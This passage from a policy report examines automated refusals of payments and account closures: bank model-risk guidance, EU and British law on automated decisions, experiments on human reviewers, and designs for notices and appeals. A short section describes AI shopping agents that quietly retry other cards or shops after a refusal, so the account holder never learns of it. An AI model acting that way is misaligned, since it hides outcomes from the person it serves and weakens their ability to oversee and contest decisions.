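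Internal auditors know the systems and can look at the records at any time, but they work for the firm that chose the threshold. American regulators address this problem in the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly rewrote in April 2026. It calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. Internal audit then evaluates whether this process is rigorous, generally without repeating the work.

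The guidance is not well suited to finding false refusals. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a few hundred failed transfers from members of a minority may cost a bank almost nothing. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but a bank that does this only for payments it allowed will find no false refusals. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, so it probably wouldn't cover a typed list of words like WePay's.

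Its treatment of purchased models is more useful. A bank should validate a score it buys and keep checking how well it performs, even if the seller withholds the code. A bank that refuses a payment because of a card network's score is therefore still responsible for checking that score.

The guidance is not enforceable. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks had relied heavily on the previous framework, from 2011, so many will probably keep their existing checks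 for a while.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which would include a language model that reviews alerts. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, with sections on documentation, audit and independent challenge. The framework recommends classifying a system by the consequences of its failure instead of its technical sophistication. This makes sense for payments, because even a simple rule can block someone's rent payment. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But the framework imposes no requirements on banks.

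*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own guide to inspecting AI in September. The guide lists questions that examiners may ask and documents they may request.

Outside auditors are more independent than a bank's own staff, but the bank usually chooses and pays them. It can also set them an easy question, such as whether any single input correlates strongly with religion. Legislators should therefore specify the measures in advance and let the supervisor appoint the auditor at the bank's expense, as British law already allows the FCA to do. The auditor, not the bank, should generate the random numbers that decide which payments to release. Otherwise the bank could release only the payments that looked safest, or quietly stop a released payment at a later step.

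### The EU AI Act's exemption for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act already requires much of this for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must keep automatic logs, their developers must examine the training data for bias, and people must be able to oversee them. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank will therefore have to meet these requirements for a model that refuses loans, but generally not for a fraud model that refuses payments.

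The classification depends on what the bank uses a system for. If the bank feeds its fraud score into loan decisions, that use would probably count as evaluating creditworthiness. If a foundation model supplied the same embeddings to the fraud and loan departments, only the loan department's system would be high-risk. Money-laundering models don't evaluate creditworthiness, so they generally fall outside the credit category even without the exception.

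The high-risk rules don't apply yet, even to loans. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the obligations unchanged. European Parliament Research expects the whole Act to take effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time.

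Removing the exception would not be enough to produce good audits. Ceccon and colleagues observe that recent regulation requires developers to look for bias but does not define a method, so a bank could comply with a weak test. Some exception is also reasonable, since a fraud model has to decide on a card payment before anyone could review it. But the need for speed does not justify exempting banks from keeping logs or testing the model for bias afterwards. A payments law could require both without classifying fraud models as high-risk.

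### When the supervisor wanted the refusals

Supervisors can demand records from every bank and compare them, which no auditor hired by a single bank can do. But supervisors may have caused the refusals themselves, as the FDIC may have done with its list of high-risk merchants. A supervisor that audits such refusals is partly judging its own advice. In the United States, banks generally may not disclose what examiners tell them in confidence, so a bank accused of excluding a customer may be unable to reveal that an examiner pressed it to.

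The protected record should therefore include contacts with officials. Whenever an examiner raises a concern about a type of customer or a threshold, the bank would add an entry with the date and the examiner's words. Someone outside the supervisor must be able to read these entries, such as an agency's inspector general or, in the United States, the Government Accountability Office. Some examiners would respond by giving their advice only by telephone, but the bank could still record the call.

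Some experts suspected that political bias affected the choice of cases in the OCC's debanking review. A supervisor could guard against such bias and make its audits more credible by setting the groups, measures and sampling method before anyone sees the results, and by publishing every bank's false refusal rates each year, whichever party is in power. Outsiders could then look for patterns that the supervisor would prefer to ignore. If twenty banks began refusing more transfers to the same country in the same year without a rise in fraud, the inspector general could check what examiners had been telling those banks.

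## Putting human review into automated refusals

An audit can take months to show that a model refuses too many honest payments, which is too late to help a tenant whose rent payment was refused this morning. A human reviewer might help, if they have time to examine the case and judge it better than the model did. Most of the law concerns whether a person takes part in a decision, but experiments suggest that legislators should worry at least as much about whether that person makes any difference.

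### Where a person can act

People have the most influence before a payment arrives, when they set the policy and the threshold. In the earlier example, raising the threshold spared 3,996 honest payments out of a million from refusal. A reviewer spending ten minutes on each would need 666 hours to clear as many. Changing the threshold should therefore require a second person's approval and a written reason, although it isn't a review of any individual case.

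When the customer pays for the coat, the bank has a second or two to answer, which is too little time for a person to review the payment. Bank transfers often allow more time. Since October 2024, British law has let payment firms delay a transfer by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which is long enough to phone the customer or ask a relief charity for its grant agreement. But an instant transfer in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, so a person can review it only after the bank has stopped it.

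After a refusal, a reviewer can unblock the card so that a second attempt goes through, though this can't bring back a missed sale. The reviewer can also correct the bank's records so that a legitimate payment doesn't count as fraud when the bank trains its next model.

Account closures leave the most time for human review, usually weeks, and they do the most damage because every later payment fails too. There is no good reason to let a model close an account without a person's approval. If a series of refusals prompted the proposed closure, that person should first check whether the refusals were correct.

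### Choosing which refusals to review

The model in the first example refused 5,795 payments out of a million. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 966 hours. A bank that handled a million payments a day would need about 138 reviewers working seven hours a day.

Good reviewers could be worth the money. Suppose they correctly judge 90% of both honest and fraudulent payments. They would release about 4,500 of the 4,995 honest payments and 80 of the 800 frauds. Raising the threshold spared fewer honest payments and let through 200 more frauds. But if the reviewers overturned only 5% of refusals, whether or not the payments were honest, the bank would pay the same wages to release about 250 honest payments and 40 frauds.

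Few banks will hire 138 reviewers, so they have to choose. Suppose a bank can afford 100 hours, or 600 reviews.

Reviewers could check the refused payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it misses the ones the model makes confidently. If a model trained on biased records gives very high scores to customers with all three purchase patterns, their payments will score far above the threshold and no reviewer will see them.

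If the bank chooses which refusals to review by the harm they could do, rent, wages and relief money come first. The bank can recognise many of these payments, such as rent paid to the same landlord every month. Ranking payments by amount alone would put a wealthy customer's €5,000 watch ahead of a poor tenant's €400 rent, so the bank should compare the amount with what the customer normally has in the account.

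Reviewing refusals when customers ask costs the bank little, and customers can supply facts that the bank lacks. However, customers who expect the bank to disbelieve them are probably less likely to ask. A random sample of refusals doesn't depend on who complains, and it is the only one of these methods that shows how often the model is wrong overall. But if a religious minority accounts for 2% of refusals, only about 12 of 600 random reviews will concern its members.

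A reasonable split might be 350 reviews chosen by harm, 150 on request and 100 at random, with closeness to the threshold used only to break ties. If reviewers found that 86 of the 100 random refusals were mistakes, the true share would probably be between 78% and 91%. Managers could use that range to judge whether they have a serious problem, but it is not precise enough to compare groups.

### When EU law requires a person

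Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise.

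A refused coat purchase is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, because the shopper can pay another way, but a refused rent payment may well be. Even then, a bank that relies on the contract or on consent only has to let the customer ask for a person to intervene, so human review usually happens on request, after the refusal. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so a charity or a gun shop that trades as a company can't use it.

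Article 22 also bans some inputs. A solely automated decision may not be based on data about religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or other sensitive matters unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal such a trait indirectly, which gives customers an argument against the use of proxies. That argument is much easier to make about a donation to a mosque than about the three purchase patterns.

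Firms used to get around Article 22 easily by splitting the decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and said that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The case concerned a loan, but if a bank refuses nearly every payment that a card network scores above 0.90, a customer could argue that the network made the decision and owes them a review.

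In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial firm €492,000 after its algorithms rejected credit card applicants who had good credit. No person had reviewed the rejections, but according to Clyde & Co, the firm broke the law by failing to explain them adequately when the applicants asked.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automating decisions about drivers without human review. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, puts the fine at €824,990,000. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated some with low ratings, and the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivation, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

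In the Uber decision, the Dutch authority treated even a temporary suspension as significant because a driver without an account can't earn. A market trader whose bank automatically places a hold on their account over a busy weekend is in much the same position, so the bank can't defend the hold simply by saying it was short.

The EU may soon loosen Article 22. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, which the digital rights group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), included an explanatory passage on the contract exception that would let a firm call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make little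 difference to card payments, where no person could decide in time, but it would weaken the case for human review of large transfers and account closures.

The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final text can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position. Until the member states and the Parliament agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

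### Article 76 and the single payment

A stricter rule will cover suspicions of money laundering from 10 July 2027, when EU Regulation 2024/1624 starts to apply. *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) lets banks make automated decisions, with or without AI, on three conditions.

The system may use only data the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning the checks on who customers are and how they use their accounts. Those checks include monitoring transactions, so a model could probably use years of purchase records, but not a marketing profile the bank had bought. Customers must also be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except where a suspicious activity report is involved.

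The remaining condition is "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an "occasional transaction", and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. An occasional transaction is normally one for somebody with no continuing relationship with the firm, such as a traveller who sends cash from a counter.

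On that reading, the requirement doesn't cover refusing a single transfer by an existing customer. A bank would need a person to refuse the traveller's €900, but its model alone could refuse the same amount from a charity that has banked there for 20 years. The requirement might still help the charity if the model moved it into a category with heavier checks, because a person would then have to be involved. It might also help if the bank refused every transfer the charity made, because the bank could hardly claim to be maintaining the relationship. Legislators could close the gap by adding "or to refuse or hold a transaction for an existing customer", perhaps above a certain amount.

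Article 76 also restricts outcomes, which goes beyond a ban on inputs. A bank may use sensitive data when strictly necessary to prevent money laundering, but its decisions must not produce "biased and discriminatory outcomes on the basis of those data". The last phrase weakens the rule, because a bank whose model penalises members of a religious minority for where they shop could reply that it never used any data on religion.

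### Britain's lighter rule

Britain replaced its own version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Firms may now generally automate significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so a firm cannot avoid the rules by having a clerk approve whatever the model recommends.

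The older, stricter rules still apply to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data such as religion or political opinion. This gives a British bank a good reason to delete those fields, since its model then falls under the lighter rules. A model that infers religion from other inputs will also fall under the lighter rules unless a court or regulator treats the inference itself as sensitive data. If neither does, banning an input would reduce the customer's protection without removing the information.

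### Do reviewers correct a biased model?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, which comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire.

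The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models received each applicant's gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models did not receive those inputs, so they were a small-scale test of an input ban. Removing the inputs lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

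The researchers assigned 460 of the professionals no AI, 474 a fair model and 477 a generic one. They warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, despite being warned.

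However, they often overruled the AI. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. A biased model can therefore change the overall result even if people often overrule it, because they don't do so in the cases where it is biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

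This is strong evidence that a warning and a power to override don't make people correct a model's bias. It is weaker evidence against human review of payments in general, because the professionals saw only the information the model had. They couldn't telephone an applicant or ask for a document, whereas someone reviewing a blocked transfer often can. Most would have earned more by following either model every time, but only a few euros were at stake. Choosing between two people is also different from deciding whether to release one payment.

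The 13 participants whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Payment reviewers who confirm a refusal don't learn whether they were right either.

Other studies, none of them about payments, point in a similar direction. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten and colleagues, who found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgment. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice from an algorithm, even after being told how it worked. They also mention successes, such as British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice. Kaya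 and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, note that few experiments have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

### When people are the problem

The record of debanking is another reason for caution, because people made many of the exclusions. The PNC employee who objected to a media company's owners had authority and plenty of information. A reviewer with similar views could read "mosque roof fund" in the reference line of a blocked transfer and leave the block in place.

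A bank can limit this risk by letting reviewers release payments but not add refusals. Every group is then at least as well off as before, but the gap between groups can still grow. In the earlier example, one group's false refusal rate was 2.3% and everyone else's was 0.3%. If reviewers looked at every refusal and released 60% of that group's wrongly refused payments but 90% of everyone else's, the rates would fall to 0.92% and 0.03%. The group's rate would then be about 31 times everyone else's, up from nearly 8 times.

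Britain has tried to deal with human motives by making a senior person answer for them. In September 2024 the FCA asked payment account providers for a statement signed by a senior manager, whom the regulator can hold personally responsible. According to PwC's *FCA asks banks to address account access concerns* (2024), the manager confirms that they are confident the firm has not denied, suspended or closed accounts because of customers' political beliefs or lawfully expressed views, and that the firm's systems and controls justify that confidence.

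The second half is more useful. A manager who could lose a career over a false statement will want to see evidence, and may force the firm to start collecting it. But the FCA made this request after finding firms' data too limited to identify such cases reliably. Its review had found no evidence of closures over political views, and it decided not to extend the analysis to more firms. The managers therefore had to express confidence based partly on records the regulator considered poor.

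The statement also covers accounts rather than individual payments, and the manager who signs it attests to the firm's reasons. A manager whose fraud model had learned to penalise donors to one party could sign it honestly, since nobody at the firm had refused anyone because of politics. For automated refusals, the manager should instead certify figures such as each group's false refusal rate and the share of refusals that reviewers reversed.

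### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist for human intervention in automated decisions. It is not written for banks, but the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), argues that companies can use it too. Much of the checklist concerns the conditions in which reviewers work.

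A reviewer needs the authority to release a payment without a manager's signature. DLA Piper point out that disagreeing with a system may take more justification than agreeing with it, in which case busy reviewers will agree. The bank could require a written reason for both decisions, or ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the score. It also has to allow enough time. If each case takes ten minutes, a reviewer can handle six an hour, so a target of 20 an hour would in practice lead reviewers to confirm most refusals.

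The most important condition for human review is probably that the reviewer has information the model did not. Someone who looks at the same inputs for ten minutes has no obvious advantage over a model trained on millions of payments. The reviewer of a suspected scam should speak to the customer, and the reviewer of a sanctions match should see a passport. The bank should hide names and reference lines from the reviewer when they aren't needed for the decision.

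The bank should also measure how often its reviewers reverse refusals. DLA Piper notes that a rate near zero can mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is really checking. The bank can tell which by releasing a random sample of the payments the model would refuse and counting how many were legitimate. If 86% of those refusals would have been mistakes and reviewers reverse only 5% of refusals, the reviewers are adding very little.

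The bank can test its reviewers for bias by slipping old cases with known outcomes into their work. Suppose it takes 200 refused payments that turned out to be honest and randomly gives half of them Muslim-sounding names. If the reviewers release 80 of the 100 payments with other names but only 60 of the 100 with Muslim-sounding names, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 500 tests. The test takes about 33 hours of reviewers' time.

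A high reversal rate is a reason to change the model. If reviewers keep releasing the transfers that migrants send their families on payday, the bank should retrain the model or raise the threshold for refusing such payments. Otherwise it will keep stopping the same kind of honest transfers every month, and most of the senders will never reach a reviewer.

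## Giving notice, reasons and an appeal

Customers can't ask for a human review unless they know that a payment failed, which firm stopped it and where to complain. When the €240 payment for the coat fails, the shopper usually sees only "card declined" on the shop's website.

### Why refusal codes reveal so little

A bank that refuses a card payment sends back a short code, which passes through the card network and the processor to the shop. Some codes are specific, such as 51, which means that the account has too little money, and 54, which means that the card has expired. But the common code 05 means only "do not honour", and banks use it for many reasons.

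Card networks designed these codes for shops, which mainly need to know whether to try the card again. Banks also have good reasons to be vague with a shop, since customers may not want a sales assistant to know they have run out of money, and a thief who learned that the amount was too high would try a smaller one. There is also no standard code that describes the combination of inputs behind a fraud score.

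The bank can still explain the refusal in its own app, where the customer has already proved who they are. But the app helps only if the bank made the decision. If the shop's fraud tool blocked the payment, the shop may still display "card declined", and the bank will correctly tell the customer that it did not refuse the payment. If the network refused the payment while the bank's systems were down, the bank's telephone staff may not know why. The shop has only the code, so it sends the customer back to the bank. Legislators could end this by requiring every refusal message to name the firm that made the decision and include a case number that the firm's staff can look up.

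Some shops also accept bank transfers through a payment initiation firm, which sends the order to the customer's bank. According to a question answered in the European Banking Authority's *Provision of rejection reasons for payment orders initiated via PISPs* (2026), some banks tell their customers "transfer limit exceeded" but send the initiation firm only a generic rejection. The authority replied that a bank must give the initiation firm any reason it would give a customer who ordered the transfer directly. But a bank that doesn't know immediately whether it will make the payment may not have to send the reason later.

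### The duty to give reasons for a refused payment

Article 79 of the current EU directive, *Refusal of payment orders*, requires a bank to notify the customer of a refusal and, "if possible, the reasons for it". The bank must also explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* impose almost the same duty in Britain. Because of the words "if possible", a bank could argue that its model produces a score and not a reason. A firm also owes this duty only to its own customers, so a shopper can't rely on it against the shop's processor.

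The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is stricter. The Council adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). It would apply 21 months after entering into force, so probably from late 2028.

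Under Article 65 of the text that the Council of the European Union circulated in April, a bank that suspects fraud in an ordinary transfer has to follow four steps:

1. Suspend the payment if there are "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud.
2. Tell the payer what information it needs, and enough about the risk for the payer to understand it.
3. Decide whether to make the payment, normally by the end of the next business day.
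4. If it refuses, give "the specific reasons for that refusal" and any procedure for correcting the decision.

For an instant transfer, the bank may skip the second step, but it has to send its reasons within ten seconds. Only software can write them that quickly, so they will probably be standard sentences linked to the inputs that raised the score most.

Article 65 also provides that an unusual payment order is not by itself enough reason to suspect fraud, and it puts the burden of proof on the bank. This could help migrants and small charities, because fraud models rely heavily on what is unusual for a customer. A bank might respond by citing two unusual features, such as a large amount and a new payee, so a supervisor should ask how often payments with that combination turn out to be fraudulent.

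The new duty applies only to refusals that follow this fraud assessment, so a charity whose transfer fails a money-laundering check may not get specific reasons. The text also makes missed fraud more expensive for banks than a wrongful refusal. If a bank has good reason to suspect fraud but lets the payment through, an honest payer bears none of the loss. Article 65 sets no compensation for a customer whose legitimate transfer the bank refuses. It also treats a refused order as one the bank never received, which makes it harder to claim for a late or failed payment.

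American law gives the shopper less. A lender that takes "adverse action" against a borrower must generally give specific reasons, or tell the borrower how to request them, within 30 days. But the CFPB's Regulation B excludes a "refusal or failure to authorize an account transaction at point of sale" from adverse action, with a few exceptions. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* confirms that the exclusion covers circumstances that "suggest that fraud is involved", such as heavy use of a card in a short time. The lender still may not discriminate when it refuses a credit card payment, but the customer receives no notice that might help them discover it. Closing a credit card account, however, usually counts as adverse action.

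### Britain's rules on closing accounts

Until this year, Britain's general rules on payment accounts did not require a bank to explain why it was closing one, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025). *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* changed this for open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must give the customer at least 90 days' notice instead of two months, and an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for them to understand the decision. "Risk appetite", the reason banks gave for more than 4,000 business closures, seems unlikely to be enough. The notice must also explain how to complain to the bank and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public service that settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

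Customers with older contracts get neither the longer notice nor the explanation. GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* reports that banks closed more than 450,000 British accounts in 2025. If closures continue at that rate, most people affected over the next few years will probably have older contracts. Legislators elsewhere could avoid this by applying the rule to every closure after a certain date.

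A bank need not give any notice if:

- it can't complete the required checks on the customer
- immigration law requires the closure
- a regulator or minister orders the closure
- it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used or will use the service in connection with a serious crime
- it reasonably believes that the customer's trade is likely to involve an offence and that the customer used the service for it

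If a customer has threatened staff or lied when opening the account, the bank can shorten the notice but must still give reasons.

The exception for serious crime is the easiest for a bank to apply too broadly. The Treasury's first draft required a reasonable belief, but firms objected that this standard would be too hard to meet. A bank might now treat a high model score as reasonable grounds. In the report's first example, 86% of the payments above the threshold were legitimate, so a score alone can be very weak evidence of crime. Legislators could bar banks from relying on a score without other evidence.

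Larger businesses can also agree to waive the new protections, but consumers, charities and the smallest firms can't. None of these rules applies to single payments, so a bank that keeps a charity's account open but refuses a third of its transfers only has to give the charity the weaker notice for each refusal.

### Explaining a refusal without revealing a report

The tipping-off rule keeps suspicious activity reports secret because a money launderer who learned of one could move the remaining money or destroy evidence. But if a bank explained every other refusal in detail, customers could infer from an unexplained refusal that the bank had filed a report.

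One solution is to send a fuller standard notice to everyone whose transfer the bank stops for a money-laundering check. It might read:

> We have stopped your transfer of €900 for a financial crime check. Please send us proof of where the money came from, the purpose of the payment and your connection to the recipient. We will decide by 5 p.m. on Thursday. You can ask for an independent review.

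This works only if everyone gets the same notice. Suppose a bank stops 1,000 transfers for such checks and reports 100 of them. If it sends a vague notice to those 100 customers and 50 others, and detailed reasons to the rest, anyone who gets the vague notice has a 67% chance of having been reported. If all 1,000 get the same notice, the chance stays at 10%, and customers can't infer from the notice who was reported.

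The treasurer of a relief charity could answer most ordinary suspicions with a grant agreement and a list of donors. But the notice would not help with an error the treasurer could not guess, such as the bank confusing the charity with another. It would also be needlessly vague for a near match on a sanctions list, because the bank can usually name the matching entry and ask for a date of birth.

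Another solution is to let an independent reviewer see the secret file. The reviewer would check the score, the analyst's notes and any report, put questions to the customer, and then tell the customer only whether the hold continues. This would make it harder for a bank to use secrecy to conceal dislike of a customer, because someone outside the bank could see if the file contained no other reason for the hold. The customer still couldn't answer evidence they hadn't seen, so the reviewer should test the bank's case as the customer's lawyer would.

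Britain's ombudsman already accepts some evidence in confidence and handles complaints that involve suspected financial crime. American law bars disclosure of the reports to nearly everyone except supervisors and law enforcement, so legislators there would have to expressly authorise the reviewer to see them. In any country, the reviewer should use the same wording for every hold that continues. Otherwise, a phrase such as "we can't discuss the evidence" would reveal that a report exists.

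Holds could also expire unless somebody renews them. This would put the burden of acting on the bank without requiring an explanation. British money-laundering law has a version of this rule. A bank that asks the authorities for permission to make a suspicious payment can generally go ahead if they don't refuse within seven working days. If they refuse, the payment stays blocked for 31 more days, unless a court extends the period.

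Expiry has two risks. A bank might renew every hold with one click, so each renewal should require new evidence and approval from someone who did not impose the hold. The length of a hold can also suggest to the customer that the bank has filed a report. If ordinary checks always ended within two days, a customer still waiting on the tenth could guess the reason. Some ordinary checks take longer because the customer is slow to send documents, which makes the guess less certain but still possible.

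The three measures work best together. The standard notice lets honest customers send useful documents quickly, expiry ends holds that the bank has forgotten, and the reviewer handles the few holds that the bank wants to renew. Money covered by a court order or a true sanctions match would have to stay blocked throughout.

### How appeals have performed

The best figures come from Britain and concern account closures. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,858 complaints about closures in the year to April 2024, 44% more than the year before. It upheld 36%, compared with 27% or less in each of the previous years, according to City A.M.'s *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*. Publicity about the Farage case may explain some of the increase in complaints, but is less likely to explain why a larger share succeeded. Across all financial products, the ombudsman upheld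 28% of complaints in the first three months of 2026.

The ombudsman's total includes 705 "restricted" closures, which involve concerns about financial crime or politically exposed persons, people whom banks check more closely because of their public positions (Kubiak, 2024, *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*). FIN.'s *Debanking complaints spike* reports that complaints of this kind had trebled. An outside body can therefore consider at least some disputes in which secrecy is likely to matter. The 36% figure combines both kinds of closure, so it doesn't show how often customers won the restricted cases.

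The uphold rate doesn't measure how many closures were wrong, because a case counts as upheld if the ombudsman changed the outcome in the customer's favour, which can mean compensation for poor treatment without a reopened account. Complainants are also a small and unusual group. Businesses made 666 of the closure complaints, The Independent reports, while several large banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in about a year. That is roughly one complaint for every 210 closures. Many of the closed accounts were probably dormant, and larger firms can't use the ombudsman, but some owners must have given up because the bank gave them no reason they could challenge.

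Much less is known about appeals against refused payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* breaks complaints down by product. A complaint about a refused transfer is therefore counted among the 32,900 about current accounts or the 8,900 about electronic money in 2025/26, along with complaints about fees or unrefunded fraud. Judging whether appeals against automated refusals work would require separate counts for refusals, holds and closures, with the share reversed and the time the appeals took.

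### Errors that affect many customers at once

An appeal normally deals with one customer, but a change to a model can block thousands of payments in an hour. If a bank lowers a threshold and stops 10,000 transfers, reviewing each for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 100 would take about 17. If 95 of those 100 were legitimate, the bank should restore the old threshold and release the remaining transfers, whether or not the customers appealed, except those with other evidence of fraud.

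Shared lists spread mistakes from one firm to others. Mastercard runs a file called MATCH, in which payment processors record merchants they have dropped. Other processors consult it before accepting a merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years. A merchant that wants its entry removed usually has to persuade the processor that added it, which may already be in a dispute with the merchant.

EU banks will exchange warnings about suspected fraudsters, and one mistaken warning could lead to others. Suppose one bank wrongly suspects a customer and warns ten others, and four of those refuse the customer's payments and add warnings of their own. A model at another bank might then count the five warnings as five separate pieces of evidence, although all five rest on one analyst's mistake. If the customer wins an appeal at the first bank, the other four banks' warnings remain.

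Each warning should therefore name the firm that first raised the suspicion and give the date, along with an expiry date that can't be extended by copying the warning. A firm that loses an appeal should have one business day to send a correction to everyone who received the warning, and the recipients should have to reconsider any refusal that relied on it. The customer should be able to appeal once, to the firm that first raised the suspicion, instead of arguing with all five.

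### When only an AI agent receives the refusal

When an AI agent shops or pays bills for a customer, a refusal may reach only the agent. If the bank refuses the customer's card for the weekly groceries, the agent might immediately try a second card and then another shop. The groceries could then arrive without the customer ever learning of the refusal.

This saves time, but it hides refusals from the people best placed to complain about them. The agent may gradually stop using the card or the shop where payments fail. The bank's refusal rate would then fall, although the customer still couldn't use the card there. Quick retries can also lead to more refusals, because fraud models often treat many attempts in a short time as a warning sign.

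The new EU rules require the bank to notify the payer "in an agreed manner", and a bank might write a contract that counts a message to the agent as notice. A better rule would require the bank to send the agent a message it can process, with the reason for the refusal, the firm that made the decision and the case number, and to notify the account holder separately. A weekly summary would be enough if a grocery payment was refused and the agent bought the groceries another way, but a failed rent payment needs an immediate alert. The time limit for an appeal should start when the account holder receives the notice.

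Agents could also make appeals much easier by finding the receipt or grant agreement and filing the complaint within seconds. But if they appealed every refusal, reviewers would have too little time for the urgent ones. Banks could let software handle appeals over small purchases and have people review those over payments whose failure does serious harm. An agent should not be able to accept an account closure or give up a claim for compensation without the customer's approval.

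### An appeal timetable

Legislators could adapt the timetable proposed below. EU and British rules give payment firms 15 business days to answer most complaints about payments, or 35 in exceptional cases, which is far too long for someone who can't buy food to wait.

| | Refused card payment | Held salary | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | In the app within one minute | Within one hour | 90 days before closure |
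| Bank's decision on appeal | Within two hours, by a person if the customer asks | By the end of the next business day | Within 15 business days |
| Access to money meanwhile | A second attempt once the customer confirms the payment | €800 within 24 hours | Account stays open until the appeal ends |
| Independent decision | Within 15 business days | Within five business days | By day 75 |
| Compensation | €25 if the bank misses a deadline | Losses, plus €50 if the hold was wrong | Losses, plus €200 if the closure was wrong |

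The customer buying the coat should rarely need to appeal. The bank asks in its app whether the customer made the payment, the customer confirms it with a fingerprint, and the second attempt goes through. If the shop or processor made the decision, the notice directs the customer to that firm instead, and the same deadlines apply.

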